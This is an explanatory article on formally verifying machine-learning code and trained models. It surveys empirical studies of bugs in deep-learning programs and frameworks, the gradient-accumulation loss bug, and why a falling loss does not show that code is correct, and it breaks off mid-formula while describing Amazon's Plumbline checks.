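# Program analysis of machine-learning code and verification of trained models

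## What is the difference between checking machine-learning code and checking a trained model?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which people write only part of the program. Their code describes a family of functions and a procedure that uses examples to pick one of them. A computer runs the procedure and stores the result as a list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what the finished program, the model, computes. The most common family is the neural network, a chain of simple steps. Each step multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed function such as relu, where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0.

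Since the late 1960s, computer scientists have developed methods for proving that a program does what it should. Every such proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what a program or model must do. Lecture slides from MIT CSAIL give the example of a square-root routine f. For every input x ≥ 0, the output must not be negative, and f(x)² must lie between (1 − ε)x and (1 + ε)x, where ε is the tolerated error. In machine learning, these methods can be applied to the code people write or to the weights produced by training, and a proof about the code may establish almost nothing about the weights.

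### From script to deployed model

For example, a small program might read handwritten digits. Its data are images of 28 by 28 pixels, each labeled with the correct digit. Software stores them as tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays of numbers. A tensor's shape is the list of its dimension sizes, so if the program lays out each image as a row of 784 pixels, a batch of 32 images has the shape (32, 784). The training script, perhaps a hundred lines of Python, loads the data and defines the network. The simplest network multiplies the batch by a 784-by-10 table of weights and adds ten more weights, which gives each image ten scores, one per digit. These 7,850 weights start out random.

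To improve them the script needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that grows as the scores depart from the right answers. Its gradient is the list of its derivatives, one per weight, and shows how the loss changes when each weight moves a little. Stochastic gradient descent draws a random batch B, computes the gradient on that batch alone, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

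θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ; B)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. The script repeats this step thousands of times.

Few scripts carry out this arithmetic themselves. Most call a framework such as PyTorch, a library that supplies tensor operations and automatic differentiation (AD), which computes a program's derivatives by applying the chain rule to its operations. The framework can pass the work to a compiler. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) divides PyTorch's compiler into three components: TorchDynamo simulates the Python code and records the tensor operations as a graph, AOTAutograd derives a second graph for the gradients, and TorchInductor translates both graphs into code for the hardware. The compilers GCC or Clang then produce machine code for ordinary processors, and Triton does so for graphics cards (GPUs), according to *Demystifying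 the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026). A model too large for one machine also needs a distributed runtime, which splits data or weights over many processors and combines the partial results. The training pipeline is all the software and data that turn the initial weights into trained ones.

The pipeline produces a weights file. For the digit reader, this file holds 7,850 numbers and no instructions. Separate inference code loads the file, converts new images into tensors and computes the scores. The conversion should match the one in the training script. The inference code may share little with that script, because engineers often export the network's graph to an exchange format such as ONNX and run it with a different library.

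Training involves random choices in the initial weights, the make-up of the batches and operations such as dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. A generator computes all these choices from a number called the random seed, so the same seed should reproduce them. However, PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2018, last updated in 2025) does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between processor and graphics card, even with identical seeds. In the experiments in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), five models of graphics card given the same seed produced identical lists of random integers up to a length of 40,960, but at 40,961 the T40, an older card, diverged from the rest.

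Rounding is the other source of variation. Computers store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest, so (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums. On a graphics card, the order of addition can depend on the batch size, and on a shared server the batch size depends on how many people are using it. A language model can therefore answer the same question differently at a busy hour, even with every deliberate source of randomness switched off.

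### Two questions in symbols

Write the pipeline as a function:

θ = Train(code, data, seed)

Code verification asks whether Train does what its description says. Let A be the procedure as the paper or design document describes it. The claim to prove is that, up to rounding,

for every data and seed, Train(code, data, seed) = A(data, seed).

Model verification starts from one particular θ. Write f_θ for the function that the network computes with those weights, C for a set of inputs and P for a property. The claim to prove, in essentially the form that MIT CSAIL gives it, is that

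for every x in C, P holds of f_θ(x).

Verifying machine-learning code means checking its behavior for all datasets and random seeds, without reference to P, whereas verifying a trained model means checking its behavior across inputs, taking the weights as given regardless of how they were produced.

A network with two weights, a and b, makes the gap visible. It computes h(x) = a·relu(x) + b·relu(−x), and its whole code is this:

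```python
def relu(z):
    return max(z, 0.0)

def h(x, a, b):
    return a * relu(x) + b * relu(-x)
```

The function h(x) = a·relu(x) + b·relu(−x) equals a·x when x is zero or more and −b·x when x is negative. With weights a = 1 and b = −1, h(x) = x, so the output can be negative; for example, h(−3) = −3. With a = 1 and b = 1, h(x) = |x|, so the output is never negative. The code is identical in both cases, and a correct training procedure can return either pair of weights, depending on the examples it receives. A proof that the Python function computes the formula exactly for all a, b and x therefore doesn't establish whether a particular trained model can give a negative output. Some facts do follow from the code alone, such as h(0) = 0 for all a and b.

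The best-known early proof about machine-learning code is in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). Selsam, Liang and Dill built a training system, Certigrad, and proved that the gradients it samples are unbiased estimates of the true gradients, meaning they are correct on average, for any network that a user assembles from its building blocks. The theorem does not cover how good the resulting model is, so they tested that by training a model and comparing it with the same model in Google's TensorFlow framework. The large majority of methods surveyed in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) instead verify trained networks, and only a few deal with training or data preparation.

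*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a model again and comparing the weights cannot replace proofs about the code, because two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end at different, equally valid weights. It proposes re-running short stretches of the original run from saved checkpoints instead. If a fraction s of the stretches is fabricated and the verifier picks k at random, the chance of catching the fraud is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, or about 99% when a fifth are fabricated and 20 are checked. This method checks a particular run, not the correctness of the code, so a scientist who faithfully executes a script with a bug in it will pass.

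Verifying a trained model also depends on code, because weights compute nothing until a program reads them. Suppose the weights file of the toy network holds 1 and −1, and a verifier proves that h(x) = x. If the inference code reads the two numbers in the wrong order, a becomes −1, b becomes 1, and the deployed function is −x. The proof is still valid for h(x) = x, but it doesn't apply to the deployed function. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem: a trained network can exist as a PyTorch module, an exported graph, a compiler's internal form, a computation on a graphics card and a formula in a paper, and a proof about one of these applies to another only if the conversions between them preserve what the network computes.

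### The methods, and the price of soundness

Checking machine-learning code and checking a trained model use many of the same techniques, which all face the same limit. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Urban and Miné explain that a tool can get around this by asking for human help, handling only some programs, or sometimes reporting a fault in a correct program, which is a false alarm. They require every formal method to be sound, meaning that it never declares an incorrect program correct.

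Several of the methods are forms of static analysis, which examines a program's text for faults without running it. The most familiar is type checking, which assigns a type (such as integer, string or tensor) to every expression and rejects code that combines types incorrectly. George and colleagues make the tensor shape part of the type, so a network whose layers have incompatible shapes fails the check before it runs.

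Abstract interpretation runs the program on descriptions of values, such as intervals, instead of the values themselves. If a = b = 1 and x lies between −1 and 1, interval analysis places relu(x) and relu(−x) each in [0, 1], so it places their sum, h(x), in [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], because relu(x) and relu(−x) are never both positive, but two separate intervals cannot express that fact. An analyser checking whether h(x) ever exceeds 1.5 would therefore raise a false alarm. The bound of 2 is correct but too loose, and false alarms of this kind result from keeping the analysis sound.

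An SMT solver is a program that determines whether logical formulas over numbers, arrays and similar objects can be satisfied, and it can check the example exactly. The user gives it the formula for h, the range of x and the negation of the property, h(x) > 1.5. The solver checks x ≥ 0, where h(x) = x ≤ 1, and x < 0, where h(x) = −x ≤ 1, and finds no solution, so the property holds. A solution would have been a concrete counterexample. Larger networks can take much longer to check because each relu has two cases, and in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each added relu.

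Proof assistants let a person build a proof that a small, heavily inspected program then checks. Selsam and colleagues give an example using the proof assistant Lean, in which a programmer wrongly codes the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) as 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove the code correct. The proof gets stuck on the goal 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false, and the right-hand side is the correct derivative. Proof assistants can handle very rich specifications, but using them takes a great deal of skilled time.

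Differential testing takes less effort but doesn't prove that code is correct. Testers run two implementations of the same computation on the same inputs and investigate any differences in the results. Developers of Theano, an early framework, received a report that a model's loss kept diverging midway through training. They agreed that a bug in Theano was the likely cause only after comparing its behaviour with that of other systems.

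Equivalence checking means proving that two programs or computation graphs give the same output for every input, not just for sampled ones. For real numbers relu(−x) = relu(x) − x, so a compiler could replace the toy network by (a + b)·relu(x) − b·x and save one relu. An equivalence checker that reasons over the real numbers will correctly find the two versions equal in real arithmetic, but they can differ in floating-point arithmetic. With a = 0.1, b = 10²⁰ and x = 1, the original returns 0.1 and the rewritten version returns (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which evaluates to 0. These weights are unrealistically large, but smaller differences in magnitude between weights cause smaller errors of the same kind. Urban and Miné warn that many tools are sound only for idealised real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers that model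 every bit handle considerably smaller networks than network verifiers that assume infinite precision.

The time lost to false alarms depends on the tool. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 alarms that an in-house analyser had raised on advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent. Reviewers had found 328 of them false. At 10 to 20 minutes each, the false alarms take about 55 to 110 hours to review. Du and colleagues blame the need to over-approximate for soundness, but this may be too simple, since Tencent's analyser also saves time by not compiling the code it examines. Astrée, a sound analyser for the C code in aircraft, handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms, according to Urban and Miné. It does this with more than 40 kinds of description, each fitted to some feature of that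 code, so its designers did the work of ruling out false alarms that Tencent's reviewers do by hand.

Most programmers have no tool like Astrée for their language. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a literature review, found recurring complaints about false alarms in over two-thirds of the papers it covered. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites a survey at Microsoft in which developers were willing to let a tool miss some real bugs if it raised far fewer false alarms. A tool that misses some bugs in this way is not sound, so a training script may still contain faults when the tool reports none.

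## What bugs occur in machine-learning programs and frameworks?

Software-engineering researchers study bugs in machine-learning code by collecting bug reports and sorting them by hand. Most focus on either programs or frameworks. A program bug is a mistake in code that uses a framework, such as a training script passing images to PyTorch in the wrong layout. A framework bug is a mistake in the framework itself, and it can affect every program that calls the faulty function.

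### Bugs in users' programs

In 2018 Yuhao Zhang and colleagues gathered 175 bugs in TensorFlow programs from GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) lists the seven root causes into which Zhang's team sorted them. One is the "unaligned tensor", an input whose shape does not match the one the network requires. The digit reader would have this bug if its script passed images of shape (32, 28, 28) to a layer that multiplies rows of 784 pixels.

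Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, widened the search to five libraries: Caffe, Keras, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch. They found 415 bugs in 2,716 well-rated Stack Overflow posts and another 555 in 500 commits (saved changes to a program's code). More than 48% were either logic bugs or data bugs, where the input is badly formatted or uncleaned. Most bugs arose while the programmer was preparing the data, and the most common result was a crash. Keras supplied 348 of the 555 bugs in commits, so it weighs heavily in these figures.

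Humbatova and colleagues wanted a full list of fault types, so they built one from scratch. They searched 564 GitHub projects that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. Of 100 bug-fixing items they inspected, 97 were unrelated to deep learning and were mostly ordinary programming errors. They then kept only items containing at least one of 105 words related to deep learning, such as "layer" or "tensor". The final sample had 1,059 items: 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 311 commits, and 271 issues (reports to a project's developers) and pull requests (proposed changes). Only 149 of these described a deep-learning fault with an identifiable cause. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more, bringing the total to 375 faults of 92 types.

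"Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems" sorts faults into five categories. *Model* faults concern the network's structure. One interviewee's team had assumed that the two halves of its network needed at least four layers each, but got better results with about half as many. *Tensors and inputs* covers data with the wrong shape or format. Another interviewee had loaded data with the channel dimension (for photographs, the colors) first instead of last, and could not explain how the program still ran. *Training* is the largest category and covers data, loss functions and hyperparameters, which are the settings that people choose before training. One developer saw accuracy change by 10% to 15% when the learning rate changed by a factor of 10 or 100. *GPU usage* includes faults in transferring data to the graphics card. *API* faults concern the use of a framework's functions, and a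 typical one is a missing call. For example, a PyTorch script that never resets its gradients adds each batch's gradient to all the earlier ones and keeps running.

Many of these faults violate no specification. A script with a poor learning rate does what its author wrote, so a proof that the code matches its description would succeed. Program analysers are much better suited to catching mismatched tensor shapes, which are wrong under any description.

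A shape error that crashes the program also takes little effort to fix. Humbatova and colleagues asked 21 other developers which faults they had met and how hard they were to deal with. Two-thirds had met wrong tensor shapes. Of these, 71% rated the effort of finding and fixing them as low, and nobody rated it as high. Nearly all (95%) had met problems with training data, and 78% of those who rated them called the effort high. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a tool that catches only the shape errors that crash saves developers less time than the frequency of such crashes would imply. This may not hold for shape errors that don't crash, like the misplaced channels.

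### Bugs inside frameworks

In *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022) examined 1,000 bugs, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. The bugs date from June 2018 to October 2021 and were all fixed in pull requests that developers had merged. Crashes were the most common symptom, accounting for 42% to 58% of bugs depending on the framework, while build failures accounted for 11% to 28%. The most common root cause was an incorrectly implemented algorithm. Chen and colleagues also used their findings to build a testing tool, Tenfuzz, which found six bugs in the then-latest version of TensorFlow, three of them previously unknown.

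In *An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch*, Ho, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) studied 194 bugs in PyTorch, as Jia and colleagues had done for bugs in TensorFlow. Of these, 35% caused a crash and 32% a functional error, where the program ran but did not work as designed. The most common causes were errors in program logic (26%) and inconsistencies between parts of PyTorch's interface (25%), ahead of wrongly implemented algorithms (12%). In one logic error, an operation that should have made an exact copy of an object left out its stored gradients. Only one bug came from mismatched dimensions, which are common in users' programs. Ho and colleagues conclude that PyTorch's bugs are more like those in traditional software than bugs specific to deep learning.

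That is encouraging for program analysis, since its standard tools were built to find ordinary bugs, but some framework bugs concern the mathematics. *Understanding Bugs in Multi-Language Deep Learning Frameworks* (2023), which covers 1,497 bugs from MXNet, PyTorch and TensorFlow, includes a class of design bugs in layers, loss functions and optimization settings. These can produce a wrong loss or gradient, and a general-purpose analyser cannot determine what the correct gradient should be. Compilers and distributed runtimes add their own bugs.

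### Silent bugs

A silent bug gives wrong results without a crash, a hang or an error message. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) studies such bugs in Keras, by then the high-level interface to TensorFlow. The study began with 1,168 closed issues that TensorFlow's developers had labeled as Keras bugs. It kept the 77 that described a real fault that others could reproduce, that didn't stop the program from running, and that the developers had since fixed. This 7% isn't the share of silent bugs among all Keras bugs, because issues could be excluded for other reasons, such as being a user's own mistake.

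Wrong calculations made up 30% of the 77 bugs, wrongly set parameters 21%, misleading messages 19% and errors in saving or reloading a model 13%. The rest were wrong shapes, runs that were slow or used too much memory, and wrongly built networks. Tambon and colleagues also graded each bug's impact from 1 to 4. Level 1 bugs affect only the display, level 2 bugs the information the user gets about the model, level 3 bugs how the model operates, and level 4 bugs its results. Thirteen of the 23 wrong calculations reached level 4.

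One level 2 bug in Keras came from averaging the mean losses of batches without weighting them by batch size. Suppose a dataset has three examples and the batch size is two, so the last batch holds a single example. If the mean loss is 10 on the first batch and 9 on the second, the mean over all three examples is (2 · 10 + 1 · 9)/3, or about 9.67. Keras reported (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5. The gradients were correct, so the bug did not affect training, but anyone comparing two models by this number could have picked the wrong one.

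In a level 3 bug, a user stored the learning rate in a variable and later set the variable to zero. The weight should then have stayed at about 0.90, but it kept falling, to 0.005, because the change did not reach the optimizer.

Their most alarming example shows how hard a silent bug is to diagnose, even afterwards. A user trained a small model to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it again and measured 50%. Tambon and colleagues put this at level 4 and attribute it to weights that changed on reloading. But the printed loss was still zero after reloading. The model chose between two classes, and its loss on an example was −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right class. When it answers wrongly, p is at most 1/2, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2. If half the answers had been wrong, the average loss would have been at least half of that, or about 0.35. More likely the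 reloaded model was as good as before and Keras miscalculated its accuracy, which would make this a level 2 bug.

### Libraries for language models

Most people who work with language models use PyTorch through libraries built on top of it, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, which loads, trains and runs models, and vLLM, which runs them quickly for many users. In *The Foundation Cracks*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected all 6,204 commits to these two libraries in 2024 and narrowed them down to 313 that fix bugs, 230 in Transformers and 83 in vLLM.

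API misuse was the leading root cause, accounting for 32% of the bugs in Transformers and 48% in vLLM. It includes passing a wrong value to a function, calling the wrong function, and leaving out a necessary call or check. Incorrectly implemented algorithms caused 30% and 33% of the bugs. In the older frameworks that Chen and colleagues studied, algorithm errors ranked first and API misuse fifth. Jiang and colleagues see a shift towards faults at the interfaces between components, which they attribute to fast-changing functions and to the mature tensor types that these libraries inherit from PyTorch. The difference may come more from the type of software than from the period, because a library that mostly calls other libraries has more chances to call them wrongly. API misuse also led only narrowly in Transformers, with 74 bugs to 68.

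Crashes were again the most common symptom, but 37% of the bugs in Transformers and 43% of those in vLLM gave wrong results without crashing. Algorithm errors and API misuse together caused 86 of these 120 bugs.

Jiang and colleagues then asked why the libraries' own tests had not caught the bugs. Transformers has 6,897 working test functions, but they caught only 14 of its 230 bugs when a developer introduced them. The team could run 139 of the bugs on its own machines. In 32% of these, no test called the faulty function. In 42%, tests called the function but never executed the path that triggers the bug. In the remaining 26%, the tests ran the faulty lines and passed.

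One bug in that last group affected MBart, a language model whose embedding table (which turns words into lists of numbers) also multiplies its output by a scaling factor. When a user changed the size of the vocabulary, the library replaced this table with an ordinary one that had no scaling factor. The test missed the bug because it checked the new table's shape, which was correct.

About a fifth of vLLM's tests are differential tests, which compare its output with that of another implementation or configuration, often Transformers. Transformers is a weak choice of trusted reference for vLLM because vLLM is partly built on it, so an error in Transformers could appear in both outputs.

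| Study | Source of bugs | Sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2018) | Programs using TensorFlow | 175 bugs | Seven root causes, including mismatched tensor shapes |
| Islam and colleagues | Programs using five libraries | 970 bugs | Data and logic bugs exceed 48% |
| Humbatova and colleagues | Programs using three frameworks, and interviews | 375 faults | 92 fault types, most of them reported under training |
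| Chen and colleagues | Four frameworks | 1,000 bugs | Incorrect algorithms are the leading cause |
| *Understanding Bugs in Multi-Language Deep Learning Frameworks* | Three frameworks | 1,497 bugs | Design bugs can produce wrong losses and gradients |
| Tambon and colleagues | Keras | 77 silent bugs | 30% are wrong calculations |
| Ho and colleagues | PyTorch | 194 bugs | Logic errors and interface inconsistencies cause half |
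| Jiang and colleagues | Transformers and vLLM | 313 bugs | API misuse is the leading cause |

### How far to trust the counts

Nearly all of these numbers depend on what people choose to post on GitHub and Stack Overflow. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed some of Stack Overflow's most active answerers, who agreed that its questions don't fully represent the problems of real projects. One said that many questions come from beginners. In their counts, wrong tensor shapes came up 21 times in the online material and 5 times in the interviews, whereas a shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024), developers often upload their code to GitHub only once the model performs well, so their earlier mistakes aren't recorded there.

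A bug also has to be noticed before anyone can count it. Chen and colleagues included only bugs with a merged fix, Tambon and colleagues included only closed, reproducible issues, and Ho and colleagues took issues in order of emoji reactions, starting with the most. These rules help select reliable cases, but they favor bugs that annoyed many people, and a crash annoys people at once. A silent bug enters the sample only if someone doubted a plausible result and then suspected the framework, and most users would probably blame their own code first. The true share of silent bugs is therefore probably higher than these studies report, though this evidence doesn't show by how much.

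The sorting of bugs into categories is also uncertain. Researchers usually measure agreement between labelers with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. After two members of Islam's team labeled the first 5% of the posts, their kappa was close to 0. A training session raised it to 0.82, and later rounds exceeded 0.9. High agreement after training shows that the labelers learned to apply the same rules, but another team might have written different rules. Tambon's three reviewers all initially chose the final category for only 31 of the 77 bugs.

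Comparing bug studies by different teams is risky. Ho and colleagues used the categories that Jia and colleagues had applied to TensorFlow, and put 2% of PyTorch's bugs under "processing" (variables wrongly initialized, assigned or formatted), compared with 22% for TensorFlow. The frameworks may differ that much, but one team may also have classified as logic errors what the other classified as processing bugs, and the two teams collected their bugs in different ways.

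Bug collections also serve as benchmarks. Researchers pair faulty programs with corrected versions and measure how many of the faults a new tool can find or repair. Jahangirova and colleagues checked 490 faults in five such benchmarks against the posts and commits they came from. They discarded 176 as unsuitable, some because the reported bug was only a how-to question and some because the faulty and corrected files were identical. Only 58 of the other 314 (18.5%) matched their source in the faulty code, the fix and the training data, and also used realistic data, not just random numbers.

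The faulty code and the fix both matched in 211 cases, or 67%, and most of the further mismatches were in the data, often because a Stack Overflow post never mentioned which data its author had used. Different data hardly matters for a shape error, which random numbers of the right shape also trigger, but it matters a great deal for a tool that claims to explain why a model trains badly. Some benchmark creators also altered the faults. In 11 cases in one benchmark, they removed a fifth of the training data from the faulty version and restored it in the corrected one, so the fix included extra data that nobody had originally suggested. Four of the five benchmarks came from researchers who were evaluating their own tools on them.

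The benchmarks are also narrow. Stack Overflow supplied 84% of the faults, and of the 90 faults that use a known, realistic dataset, 48 use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Good results on these benchmarks may be weak evidence that a tool works on larger models.

Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 165 faults, waiving their conditions on data for the benchmark of shape errors, and succeeded with 86 (52%). Of these, 67 were shape errors. They reproduced only 19 of the 42 other faults. Outdated software versions caused 40 of the failures. In nine cases from one benchmark, the corrected program scored better than the faulty one, but over 20 runs of each, the difference was too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs.

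## Do a falling loss and a good test score show that the code is correct?

After writing a training script, a developer usually checks that the loss falls and then measures the test score, the model's accuracy on examples it did not train on. A loss that never falls is good evidence of a mistake, but a falling loss and a high test score are much weaker evidence that the code is correct. This is because a great many faulty programs also train more or less successfully, and nobody knows in advance what score the correct program would have reached.

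### Why training tolerates faults

Gradient descent can work with a wrong gradient. Let g be the list of numbers that the code computes in place of the true gradient, and let ∂ᵢL be the true derivative of the loss for weight i. For a small step size η,

L(θ − η·g) ≈ L(θ) − η · (g₁·∂₁L + g₂·∂₂L + …)

The loss falls whenever the sum in brackets is positive. Suppose a bug multiplies some entries of the true gradient by 8 and sets others to zero. Each term is then 8, 1 or 0 times a square, so the sum stays positive unless the bug has set every nonzero entry to zero. The network may learn more slowly or end up with worse weights, but the loss still falls.

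Other bugs don't affect the gradient calculation but change the training data. Suppose the digit reader's loading code swaps the rows and columns of every image. The simple network receives the 784 pixels as a list, with no information about which ones are neighbors, so it learns just as well from the rearranged list. The test score is just as good because the same code loads the test images. The bug shows up only when separate inference code loads an image without the swap.

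Ordinary software testing avoids such problems by comparing the output with a known answer. A tester can write down the correct output of a sorting program, but people train a model because they cannot write down its weights. *Improving the Reliability of Deep Learning Software Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, explains that the expected output of framework functions is also hard to know. Its tool, CRADLE, therefore uses differential testing, and it found 12 bugs in TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano. Any such comparison needs a trusted reference, which is an independent result or implementation assumed to be correct.

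### The loss-averaging bug

One bug of this kind affected widely used training code until 2024. A language model's loss is the mean over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) it has to predict. When a batch is too large for a graphics card's memory, engineers split it into micro-batches, compute a gradient for each, and add up the gradients before updating the weights. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as the full batch.

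Let micro-batch i have mᵢ tokens with total loss Sᵢ, and let there be G micro-batches. The correct loss is

(S₁ + … + S_G) / (m₁ + … + m_G)

but the code computed the mean of the means,

(S₁/m₁ + … + S_G/m_G) / G

Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. Their mean losses are 2 and 1, which average to 1.5, but the correct mean over all 100 tokens is 110/100, or 1.1. The gradient has the same error, because each token in the short micro-batch counts five times as much as it should (1/20 instead of 1/100), and each token in the long one counts a little over half as much as it should (1/180 instead of 1/100).

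The loss function itself was correct, so a test of it alone would pass. A test of accumulation on texts of equal length would also pass, because the two formulas agree when all micro-batches have the same number of tokens. Training went on as usual, since the code was still lowering a weighted average of the right quantities.

According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), someone first noticed the discrepancy in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth, which makes software for training existing language models further, kept the effective batch at 16 texts and varied only the number of pieces it was split into. The loss was higher with more pieces. Adding up the gradients in higher precision made no difference, which counted against the popular theory that rounding was the cause. When Unsloth's developers removed the division by token count, all the curves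 coincided, which showed that the denominator was the cause.

Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss. In the example above, if the short micro-batch had a total loss of 10 and the long one 180, the faulty code would report 1.5, which is below the correct value of 1.9. The effect on the finished model is less clear. Unsloth trained a small set of added weights and measured how far they ended up from those of a full-batch run. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces rose. Unsloth attributes a distance of 0.0068 to rounding. It did not report whether the resulting models were any worse.

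Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed the bug in the Transformers library a day later and gave the correct rule, which is to divide the total loss by the total number of tokens that are not padding, the filler that makes texts equal in length. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now gives a more exact rule, which also leaves the first token of each text out of the count, because a model predicts each token from the ones before it and so the first is never a target.

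This bug was unusually easy to confirm because full-batch training provided a trusted reference. Anyone could have run both versions and compared the results, but for three years few people seem to have done so.

### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can plant faults in a program and measure how often the test score reveals them. In mutation testing, a tool makes one small change to a correct program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, to produce a mutant. Jia, Zhong and colleagues, in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, mutated three versions of a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, built on Theano, TensorFlow and Keras. They changed only lines that run during training, in both the programs and the libraries. Of the 1,832 mutants, 727 crashed, 4 hung and 1,101 (60%) ran to the end without an error message.

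Jia and colleagues conclude that most of the 1,101 mutants had an insignificant effect on accuracy, but their method cannot show how many did. They trained each mutant only once and compared each framework's mutants, as a group, with the clean runs. The two groups did not differ significantly for Theano and TensorFlow. For Keras, the difference was significant until the team removed five mutants with impossible accuracies, one of which was 884,543. A comparison of groups can hide serious individual faults, and 50 mutants did score far below the rest. Some of the others were not really faults. For example, one made the program take the wrong branch of an if-statement, but both branches did the same thing.

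In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived 35 mutation operators, or rules for planting a fault, from three collections of real bugs, including the taxonomy of 92 fault types. They left out faults that always cause a crash. Some operators change the training data, for example by mislabeling some examples, and others change the learning rate, the loss function or the network's layers. The tool implements 24 of the operators, and 20 applied to at least one of the five systems studied, which read digits, recognized speakers, recommended films, steered a simulated car and estimated where an eye was looking.

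The team trained every faulty setting 20 times and compared it with 20 runs of the original. They counted a fault as detected if the difference in scores on the training data was statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation in size. Of 670 settings, 390 (58%) did not meet this test. This is not the rate at which ordinary bugs escape notice, because for many operators the tool searched for the mildest fault it could still detect, which produced many borderline settings. Many operators also imitate poor choices more than coding errors. Even so, more than half of the faulty settings went undetected with 20 runs on each side, which is far more than most developers would do.

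Whether a test reveals a fault also depends on the choice of test examples. Humbatova and colleagues built an easy test set for the digit reader by keeping only the 4,813 of its 10,000 test images on which the model was completely confident. They then measured the share of faults detectable on the training data that each test set also revealed, leaving out operators with too little statistical power to judge. The full set revealed all of them, and the easy set revealed 12%. For the simulated car, the full set of 2,432 images revealed 77%, and a reduced set of 1,000 of those images revealed none.

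### The spread between identical runs

Planted faults are hard to detect partly because correct code's scores vary between runs. Pham, Qian and colleagues trained each of six networks 16 times with identical code, data and settings (*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, 2020). The final accuracy of one small network, LeNet5, ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. After they excluded runs that had plainly failed, the largest accuracy gap between a network's best and worst runs was still 10.8 percentage points.

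Most of that spread comes from deliberate randomness, so they fixed every random seed and trained again. The accuracy of a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, still varied from 77.3% to 80.2% on the same graphics card with the same library versions. Its accuracy on pictures of camels varied from 38.1% to 90.5%. The libraries caused the remaining variation. Besides rounding, parallel loading can change the order of the data, and the software picks whichever calculation routine ran fastest at the start.

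A bug that lowers accuracy by one point is well inside this range. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a gap of 2.9 points between the best and worst of 16 runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.8. By the usual formula, a tester then needs about 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of half a point, and about 250 for a loss of 0.2 points. These estimates use the worst case that Pham and colleagues measured with fixed seeds, and a network whose accuracy varies less would need fewer runs. But even a few dozen runs is impractical for a large language model, and repeated runs were uncommon for small ones. Of 225 papers in their survey that trained and evaluated such systems, about a fifth repeated identical runs to measure the variation.

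Final scores would not be comparable even if all the randomness were removed. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) recounts an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent can lead to a substantially different result. A correct edit that only changes how a sum is rounded could therefore move the final score as much as a new seed does. Two versions are easier to compare after a single training step, before small differences have grown.

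### Checking each part against a trusted reference

Amazon uses this approach. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that checks the parts of a training run separately, each against a trusted reference that the code under test did not produce. Its references are of five kinds:

- the files of the model's official release, such as its original weights and its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens
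- the training framework's own declarations and published recipe
- results that a formula gives exactly, such as the sum that several processors should reach when they combine known numbers
- an independent implementation or recomputation
- the state that the run itself saved

Several of Plumbline's checks create a situation in which the right answer is known. To test loading, Plumbline first sets every weight to NaN ("not a number"), so any weight that the loader skips is still NaN after loading. To test exporting, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero and then checks that the exported weights equal the originals bit for bit. When a check has to allow for rounding, Plumbline also runs it on a copy of the input that contains a planted fault, and the check passes only if it catches that fault.

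The step check deals with gradients. It runs one training step in the framework and the same step in the model's original code, on an ordinary processor, in higher precision and one document at a time. For each group of layers it then computes

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

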